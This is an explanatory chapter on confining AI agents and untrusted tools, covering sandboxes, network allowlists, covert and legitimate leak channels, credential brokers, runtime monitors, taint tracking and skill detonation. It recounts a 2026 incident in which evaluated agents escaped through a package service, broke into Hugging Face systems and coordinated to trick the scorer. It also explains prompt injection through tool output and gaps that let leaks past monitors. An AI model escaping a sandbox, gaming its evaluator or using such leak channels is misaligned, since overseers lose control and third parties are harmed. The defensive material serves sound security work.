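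An agent is easy to confuse in this way because it accepts requests in ordinary language from many sources. Suppose the agent can write anywhere in Ana's home folder, and the converter prints a request to copy the new spreadsheet over her list of approved supplier accounts. If the agent complies, the converter has changed a file it couldn't reach directly, even though its sandbox worked perfectly.

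Podala Narasimha recommends that a tool server allow an action only if both the agent and the user who made the request are permitted to take it. A clerk without payment rights then can't get the agent to pay an invoice. But this wouldn't protect Ana's list, because she is allowed to change it and the agent is acting for her. It would be safer to give the agent access only to the output folder while it handles the converter's output.

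### When the converter needs a download

Now suppose a new version of the converter needs a PDF library that isn't on the machine, and tries to download it from a package registry. Ana has to relax the network rule, and her choice determines how far the converter can reach:

| Network rule | What the converter can reach |
|---|---|
| Any address | The whole internet |
| An allowlist with the registry's hostname | Every package that any stranger has published there, and anything else the registry offers at that address |
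| An internal copy of the registry | The copy, and whatever the copy will fetch on request |
| No network, after the agent has installed the library | The library |

An allowlist permits the destinations on it and blocks all others. Podala Narasimha points out that it has to list hostnames, because their numerical addresses change. But a hostname can cover very different actions. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media site, where reading a post may be harmless but writing one may reveal a secret. The npm registry accepts new packages at the same hostname it uses for downloads. Unless Ana's firewall also distinguishes publishing from downloading, a malicious converter could use an attacker's npm account to publish her invoices as a package.

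The last row avoids this by splitting the work. One sandbox has network access but no invoices, and the agent uses it to fetch an exact version of the library and check its hash. A second sandbox has the library and the invoices but no network access. Podala Narasimha relates this kind of separation to an idea popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to something sensitive and a way to communicate with the outside. The second sandbox has no way to communicate with the outside, though a bad library could still put wrong amounts in the spreadsheet.

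### How much a permitted channel can leak

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the program can leave data for its owner to collect. Legitimate channels have another purpose but can also carry a message. His example is the bill, since a program that influences the amount can encode data in it. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a program might use the processor heavily to signal a 1 and leave it mostly idle to signal a 0, while another program measures how much the machine slows down.

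The leak through a legitimate channel is easy to calculate. Suppose Ana lets the converter download packages while it has the invoices, but only from a list of 1,024, and blocks all uploads. Each request is a choice among 1,024 names, which conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to anyone who can read the registry's logs. Over 1,000 requests that makes

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits = 1,250 bytes.

This is less than a page of text, but secrets are short enough that 26 requests can carry a 256-bit key. The 18 digits that identify a German bank account take about 60 bits, so 240 requests could carry the account numbers of 40 suppliers.

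Capping the number of requests reduces the leak. Five requests would convey at most 50 bits through the choice of names, plus whatever the converter can encode in their timing. Lampson's remedy is masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. If the agent chooses the packages before the converter sees an invoice, the choice can't leak anything about the invoices. Masking also applies to the spreadsheet if someone outside the firm will receive it. The converter could encode 159 bits in the order of 40 different rows, which have 40! possible orders, and the agent can remove that channel by sorting them.

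Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory between runs. Otherwise the converter could store an account number during one run and send it during a later run that has network access. Each run therefore needs a fresh sandbox.

Covert channels are harder to close. Adding noise only slows the leak, as with Spectre. Lampson suggested limiting their capacity, which would take fewer resources than blocking them. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. For most owners, a slow leak matters less than a carelessly written network rule.

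Another of Lampson's rules is that if a confined program calls a second program that the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they were allowed to use an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had wider access than the sandboxes, and the agents got out through it.

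According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

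METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, produced the independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

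METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators read over a thousand very long transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. A blocked agent may try every service it can reach, so the owner has to treat each of those services as part of the sandbox's boundary.

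OpenAI's staff also had earlier warnings. One team saw an agent with unauthorised internet access in late May, and on 27 June an alert led responders to unusual activity in the package service. On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, engineers tightened access to the service, and evaluations resumed three days later.

Afterwards OpenAI changed both the permissions and the isolation:

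- High-risk programs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled service that supplies cached web content.
- Code from high-risk or untrusted models has to run in virtual machines.
- Separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider group of machines have to fail together before a program can get out.
- Engineers are isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still use.

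OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 26 August, when both accounts appeared, OpenAI said much of this work was still under way. METR's investigation didn't cover the changes, so the evidence for them is OpenAI's own description.

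### Working out permissions from the code

Ana could write the converter's permissions by hand because it does one simple job. For a tool server with dozens of operations, she would be guessing. Adam and colleagues, at Brown University, propose to derive the permissions from the code instead. Their system works in four steps:

1. An analyser goes through the tool's code without running it and lists its effects, meaning the ways it can read or change anything outside itself.
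2. The tool's developer wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which checks the actual file name or address at the moment of use.
3. The analyser confirms that no effect lacks such a sandbox and that no code can alter a sandbox's settings.
4. When the agent wants to call the tool, software on the user's side compares the effects with the current policy. It then blocks the call or sends along settings for that call alone.

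In one example, a tool is described as only writing text to a file, but its code also sends the length of the text to an outside server. The analyser lists both a file write and a network write, so a policy for confidential work can block the network write. The analyser can't tell in advance which file the tool will write to, because the file name is supplied when the tool is called, so the small sandbox determines it then.

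Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on one tool server written in Rust. They recorded three sessions between a programmer and an agent, each in a harmless and a harmful version, and replayed them under four kinds of protection. In one session, the agent copied a settings file into a project and then published the project. In the harmful version, that file contained a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
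|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases are enough to show that the idea can work, but too few to measure how often it would fail. The prototype also received a suitable policy for every call, and these policies are the hardest part to supply in practice. Developers have to modify their tools, and the analysis is harder for Python and JavaScript, which many tool servers are written in. If the server runs on someone else's machine, the user also needs hardware attestation to know that the server is running the analysed code.

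The analysis finds what a tool does, but somebody still has to decide whether it should.

### What people do with approval prompts

Many agents leave such decisions to the user by stopping to ask before a risky action. The idea goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder, whose glossary includes the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. Asking works only if the person reads and understands the question. Adam and colleagues object that frequent prompts tire people out, and that users may not understand what a shell command will do.

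In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more. In both groups, only 17 per cent paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Of the survey's respondents, 3 per cent correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

Browser warnings have been more effective, according to Devdatta Akhawe and Felt's 2013 analysis of more than 25 million of them. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and a quarter of Chrome's. They also ignored a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates and 70 per cent of Chrome's. The browsers had different users, but the gap suggests that a warning's design and frequency affect whether people heed it. Neither study involved agents, whose prompts can arrive many times an hour and interrupt work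 the user wants finished.

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, because actions inside it need no approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. OpenAI's Codex can have a second model review requests for extra access, and then block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it examined.

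Some permissions can be granted without a separate prompt. When a Mac user picks a file in the "Open" window of a sandboxed app, macOS gives the app access to that file. Similarly, Ana could drag forty invoices onto the converter, which would both tell it what to convert and give it access to those files, much as a capability does.

### Keeping secrets outside the sandbox

Some programs can't work without a secret. Suppose the converter has to look up exchange rates from a paid service that requires an access key. A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the key and uses it on the converter's behalf:

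1. The converter asks the broker for the dollar rate on 3 March, without supplying a key.
2. The broker checks that the request is of a permitted kind, here a currency and a date.
3. It adds the key and contacts the service over its own encrypted connection.
4. It returns the rate to the converter.

The key never enters the sandbox, so the converter can't copy it into the spreadsheet. The broker must also make sure the service's reply doesn't contain the key. Each request can still leak about 13 bits of information to the service, because 30 currencies and 365 dates allow 10,950 possible requests.

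Podala Narasimha builds the same separation into a design for agents that manage large groups of containers. Tool servers hold the credentials, and a gateway checks each request before it reaches the servers. The sandboxes that run generated code get no credentials. He reports no measurements of how well the design works or how much it slows agents down.

A program can misuse a key it never sees by asking the broker to use it. If the broker held the firm's bank login and made any payment on request, the converter could still pay a stranger. The broker's rules therefore have to cover the amount and the receiving account as well as the type of request, like the payment preconditions in an action certificate.

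The broker is also a deputy with more authority than its callers. Like OpenAI's package service, it is a permitted service with wider access than the sandbox. If it has a flaw, every key it holds may be at risk. Its operator can limit the damage by using narrow, short-lived keys. A thief would gain little from a key that works for ten minutes and can only look up exchange rates.

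## Monitoring a program while it runs

A credential broker can check each request separately, but whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the program did earlier. Suppose a new version of the invoice converter looks up exchange rates online and also reads a secret file of suppliers' bank details. Ana can no longer ban all connections, but she can still require that the converter send nothing over the network after it reads the secret file. To enforce this, she needs a runtime monitor, a mechanism that observes a program's actions as they happen and can stop or change them.

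### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. In its simplest form, a security automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a transition rule δ. The states record whatever matters about the past. When the program attempts action a while the automaton is in state q, the action goes ahead if δ(q, a) gives a next state, and the automaton moves to that state. If δ(q, a) is undefined, the host stops the program before the action happens.

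Ana's rule needs only two states, "clean" and "has read":

| State | Read the secret file | Send | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | move to "has read" | stay in "clean" | stay in "clean" |
| has read | stay in "has read" | undefined, so stop | stay in "has read" |

Three short traces show how it works:

| Actions the program attempts | States of the automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|
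| send, read, write | clean, clean, has read, has read | The program finishes |
| read, write, send | clean, has read, has read | The host stops the program before it sends |
| send, read, send | clean, clean, has read | The host allows the first send and stops the program before the second |

This monitor would stop a harmless converter that reads the bank details and then asks for the dollar rate on 3 March. The request would be the same whatever the secret file contained, but the automaton records only that the program has read the file. The programmer could avoid the problem by fetching the rate before reading the file.

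The monitor would also miss a leak if the converter copied the bank details into its spreadsheet without sending anything, and a backup program then uploaded the output folder. The upload isn't one of the converter's actions, so the automaton would stay in "has read". Schneider warns that such an automaton matches the owner's informal rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

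Other policies need more states. If a policy caps an agent's payments at €10,000 a day, the state has to include the running total. Ana can give each rule its own automaton, and the host then stops the program if any automaton has no transition for the program's next action. The slowdown depends mainly on how often the monitor has to act. Checking every machine instruction would be very slow, but a system call already switches the processor into the kernel, so a check there adds little delay.

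### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

In 2000 Schneider proved that a monitor which can only halt a program enforces safety properties and nothing else. His argument rests on what such a monitor has to work with:

- It observes one run, so the policy must judge each run separately.
- It has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the policy, the monitor has to stop it, even if a later action might have put things right, because the program could end at any moment.
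- It has to act after a finite number of steps, so every forbidden run must contain a point by which it has already gone wrong.

A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, since every violation includes a step that nothing later can repair. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has just paid a seller. An automaton can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't force delivery, because the program can stop instead.

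There are also safety properties that a monitor can't enforce by halting the program. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for a reply" is one, because a customer who is waiting when the program halts will keep waiting. A monitor can enforce the converter's 60-second limit by halting the converter, because that limit only restricts how long the converter runs.

### Holding actions back

A monitor that can also suppress or insert actions is called an edit automaton. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) requires that the monitor's output obey the policy and that the monitor not change the meaning of a program that already obeys it.

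Their example is a market in which a program must pay for any apples it takes and take any apples it pays for, in either order.

| What the program attempts | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| pay for 3, browse, take 3 | browse, take 3, pay for 3 |
| pay for 3, browse, end | browse |
| take 3, browse | a warning, and no sale |

In the first row, the monitor suppresses the payment, lets the browsing through, and inserts the payment once the program takes the apples. A monitor that can only halt the program has no good choice when the program tries to pay. If it allows the payment, the program may end without taking the apples, but if it halts the program, it may stop a run that was about to become valid.

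Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any policy that judges each finite run on its own, provided a computer can decide whether a given run obeys the policy. The monitor holds back the program's actions until the run so far obeys the policy, then releases them all. It could hold back the converter's spreadsheet until every invoice has a row, which a monitor that can only halt the program could not guarantee.

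Holding back actions is difficult because the program has to carry on without their results. A converter that asks for the dollar rate can't calculate the next row until the answer arrives. If every valid action must take effect before the program attempts the next one, and nothing limits the order in which a program may act, edit automata can again enforce only safety properties. Holding back works much better for files, because the host can let the program read and change a private copy. Sandlock's supervisor does this when it redirects the converter's changes.

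### Why one run can't reveal a leak

Ana originally worried that the secret might influence what leaves the machine. Suppose program A reads a confidential invoice and outputs "ready" if the total is over €10,000 and "done" otherwise. Program B reads the same invoice and always outputs "ready".

| Total on the invoice | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| €12,000 | read, report "ready" | read, report "ready" |
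| €8,000 | read, report "done" | read, report "ready" |

Program A leaks the invoice total and program B doesn't, but both take the same actions on the €12,000 invoice. A monitor that bases its decisions only on those actions must treat them the same way. You can tell that the total influenced A's report only by comparing A's two runs. "Secrets don't influence outputs" is therefore a property of a set of runs, and no automaton that reads a single run can decide it.

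A monitor can even create a leak by halting a program. Suppose a program reads a secret bit, tosses a coin and reports the result. All four combinations of secret and report can occur, so the report reveals nothing about the secret. If a monitor stops every run in which the report would differ from the secret, only two combinations remain, and anyone who receives a report learns the secret. Stopping a run can never break a safety property, which is one reason monitors enforce such properties well.

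As Schneider points out, monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce something stricter. The two-state automaton, for example, stops program B as well as program A if the report goes over the network.

### Rewriting the program first

The host can also rewrite the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues require the rewritten program to obey the policy, and to behave as before if the original already obeyed it. A rewriter can place an entire security automaton inside the program. Schneider and a colleague built prototypes that did this for Intel machine code and for Java, leaving out checks wherever they could not make a difference.

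Rewriting can also enforce some policies about secrets that a monitor can't. Hamlen and colleagues describe a folder containing a file whose existence is secret. A program obeys the policy if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. No monitor can decide this for every program, because that would mean comparing the program's behaviour with and without the file on all inputs. A rewriter doesn't have to decide it, because it can replace each request for a list of the folder's contents with one that leaves out the secret file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file without changing the behaviour of those that would have ignored it. A container has a similar effect when the owner leaves the file out of its folder tree.

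This works only if the program can do its job without the secret. The converter needs the bank details, so hiding them would break it. Rewriting also has limits. For example, Hamlen and colleagues show that no rewriter can enforce the policy that a program must stop on at least one input. The rewriter also becomes part of the trusted computing base unless someone proves its output correct. In his doctoral dissertation, Hamlen presented a rewriting system for Microsoft's .NET platform with a formal proof that the rewritten code satisfies the policy.

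### Following labelled data

If a program needs both a secret and the network, the monitor can try to follow the secret. Taint tracking attaches a label to secret data and copies the label to anything the program computes from it. When the converter reads an account number, the number gets a label, and so does the text "Pay to" followed by that number. A request for the dollar rate has no label. The monitor stops the program from sending labelled data over the network and allows everything else.

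This fixes both faults in the two-state automaton. The converter can request exchange rates after reading the bank details. If the host keeps labels on files too, the spreadsheet is still labelled when the backup program tries to upload it.

But a program can reveal a secret without copying it, by using it to choose what to do next. Programmers call this an implicit flow. Suppose s is a secret bit:

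1. Set c to 0.
2. If s is 1, set c to 1.
3. Send c.

The program sends the value of s, but c only receives the constants 0 and 1, which have no label. If the monitor labeled anything that changes inside a branch that depends on a secret, it would block the program when s is 1. But when s is 0, the second step changes nothing, so c has no label and the program sends 0. The recipient learns s either way, because receiving nothing means that s is 1. Sixty repetitions would reveal a whole German account number.

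To catch this, the monitor has to account for code that didn't run, which requires analyzing the program as well as the trace. It could instead label everything the program does after any branch on a secret. Most programs that handle a secret soon branch on it, so this monitor would be nearly as strict as the one with two states.

### A trial run before installation

Install-time scanners judge a skill by its files, but SkillDetonate runs the skill in a sandbox and follows labelled data through it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloak and Detonate*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

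1. An agent inside a Docker container receives the skill and carries out its instructions.
2. If the agent or a script opens a sensitive file outside the skill, such as a login key, a virtual file system returns a marker such as #data7 instead of the contents. Other files outside the skill appear not to exist.
3. eBPF programs record which process reads and writes which file. Once a process has read labelled data, every file it writes afterwards gets the label.
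4. If a script creates new instructions in the skill's folder, the agent receives those too.
5. The system reports a violation if labelled data goes to an address outside an allowlist. It also reports one if the skill writes outside approved folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

The markers solve a problem specific to agents. A language model uses everything in its context to produce each word, so ordinary taint tracking can't tell which words came from a secret. In the trial, the model receives only the marker #data7. If it later puts #data7 into a web request, the request must contain something from that file. Because the model never receives the secret itself, it can't reword it beyond recognition.

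Labelling whole processes is crude, but it works even if a script compresses or encrypts the data, and it covers implicit flows from one file to another inside a process. The markers don't help with implicit flows through the model. If a skill's instructions make the agent open one web page when a key begins with "A" and another when it doesn't, neither request contains the marker, but the choice of page reveals whether the key begins with "A".

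Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on 150 constructed attacks, each in its original form and in two disguised forms, and it caught 96.7 per cent. It flagged 3 of 150 harmless skills, or 2 per cent. On 622 malicious skills from the wild, it caught an average of 87.3 per cent across the same three forms. The table compares it with two other detectors on the undisguised skills only:

| Detector | How it decides | Constructed attacks caught | Wild skills caught | Time per skill | Tokens per skill |
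|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner | Mainly rules about the files | 64.0% | 98.6% | 21 s | 5,600 |
| A plain agent | A model's answer to "is this malicious?" | 55.3% | 84.1% | 38 s | 2,600 |
| SkillDetonate | Actions during a trial run | 98.0% | 87.6% | 153 s | 14,100 |

The scanner's 98.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the wild skills come from Guo and colleagues' collection, which a single campaign dominates. A rule that recognises that campaign scores very well, and SkillDetonate's 87 per cent likewise mostly measures how it handles that campaign. Ji and colleagues also excluded 81 wild skills that they couldn't reproduce in a single Linux sandbox, as well as constructed attacks that work by deceiving people.

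The labels mainly prevent false alarms on harmless skills. Without them, false alarms rose from 2 to 16 per cent, while detection of the constructed attacks fell only from 96.7 to 95.8 per cent. Harmless skills often open a sensitive file or use the network, and the labels show whether the two are connected.

A false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would still mean about 1,300 false alarms across all the skills on ClawHub in April 2026. The trials would take 117 days of machine time, which a marketplace could spread over many machines. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* treats two and a half minutes as acceptable for a check that runs once per installation.

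### Code that waits

Most of the skills found in the wild that SkillDetonate missed did nothing harmful during the trial, usually because the agent read the malicious instruction and didn't follow it. In other cases, the attacker's server was gone or the skill needed an account that the sandbox lacked. A few trials ran past the 15-minute limit.

Malicious code can also stay inactive until a trigger occurs. A converter that leaks the bank details only after 1 January 2027 will leak nothing in a trial or an ordinary test before then. The tester could set the sandbox's clock forward, but would have to guess how far. The trigger could also be an invoice from a particular supplier, and the trial folder may not contain one.

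Ji and colleagues suggest running skills repeatedly in more varied and realistic environments, and training agents to follow every branch of a skill's instructions. These changes would catch more, but a trial can't replace a monitor in Ana's own sandbox, because the monitor would still be running on 1 January.

### Rules and models for tool calls

A monitor for an agent usually checks tool calls, such as "send this email" or "pay this account". Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others use a language model to judge whether the call fits the user's request. A rule that Ana's agent may pay only accounts on her approved list takes almost no time to check and gives the same result every time. But it allows a payment of €2,600 for a €2,500 invoice unless she has also written a rule about amounts. A language model might flag the extra €100 without such a rule, but it could also miss it.

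CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, combines rules with taint tracking. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any outside data. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads emails and web pages. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. On AgentDojo, a collection of office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without protection, and used nearly three times as many tokens. CaMeL guarantees only what its rules cover, and a malicious email can still lead to a false summary.

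Meta's LlamaFirewall, also from 2025, includes a monitor that uses a model to check whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. On AgentDojo, the monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6 to 2.9 per cent, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from about 48 to 43 per cent. The monitor also requires an extra call to a large model while the agent works.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for a model that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 ordinary actions a day would have about two wrongly blocked. It also missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

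Each system's developers ran their own tests, with different models and definitions of failure, so the figures don't show which approach is better. They do show that a rule monitor mostly fails where its owner has left something out of the rules, as in Koomullil's file tests, while a model used as a monitor can fail even on a case that its instructions clearly cover.

Rules also have to apply at a level where a monitor can tell what an action does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent in a web browser may issue only clicks and keystrokes, and that nobody could write a sensible policy for those. A system called ceLLMate therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment looks different from loading a page.

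Ana can combine both kinds of monitor by letting the model block calls that the rules allow, but never permit calls that the rules forbid. The model may then waste her time by blocking a harmless call, but if it misses a harmful one, she still has the protection of the rules. If the model can override a rule, its mistakes can remove that protection.

### What can be undone

When a monitor stops a program, the host may have to reverse half-finished work. How much it can reverse depends on what the program has already affected:

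| Effect | Can the host undo it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A changed or deleted file | Yes, if it kept a copy | Whatever other programs did after reading the changed version |
| A change to a database | Yes, until the database commits it | After that, the owner needs a correcting entry |
| A secret in the program's memory | Yes, by ending the program and erasing its memory | Any copy that has already left the sandbox |
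| A stolen access key | No, but the owner can replace it | Anything the thief did before then |
| An email or an upload | No | The recipient's copy |
| A bank payment | Usually not | The owner has to ask for the money back |

A saved copy is enough for the first row only if the host also knows which programs have read the file since it was changed. If another program has used the changed version, the host also has to reverse that program's work and the work of any program that relied on it. Databases avoid this by hiding unfinished changes from other programs until the changes are committed.

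When an action has effects outside the machine, the monitor has to hold it back until nothing can require reversing it. Ligatti and colleagues' market monitor works this way, and it can't take back a sale once it has released it. The drawback is delay. An email can wait in a queue for ten minutes, but the monitor can't hold a request for an exchange rate until the end of a run that depends on the answer.

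Suppose a monitor stops the converter at the thirty-first of forty invoices. If the host has kept the spreadsheet in a private copy, it can discard the thirty rows already written. But if the agent has been paying suppliers as each row appeared, discarding the rows doesn't reverse the payments. The agent should pay nobody until the converter has finished and the host has released the whole spreadsheet.
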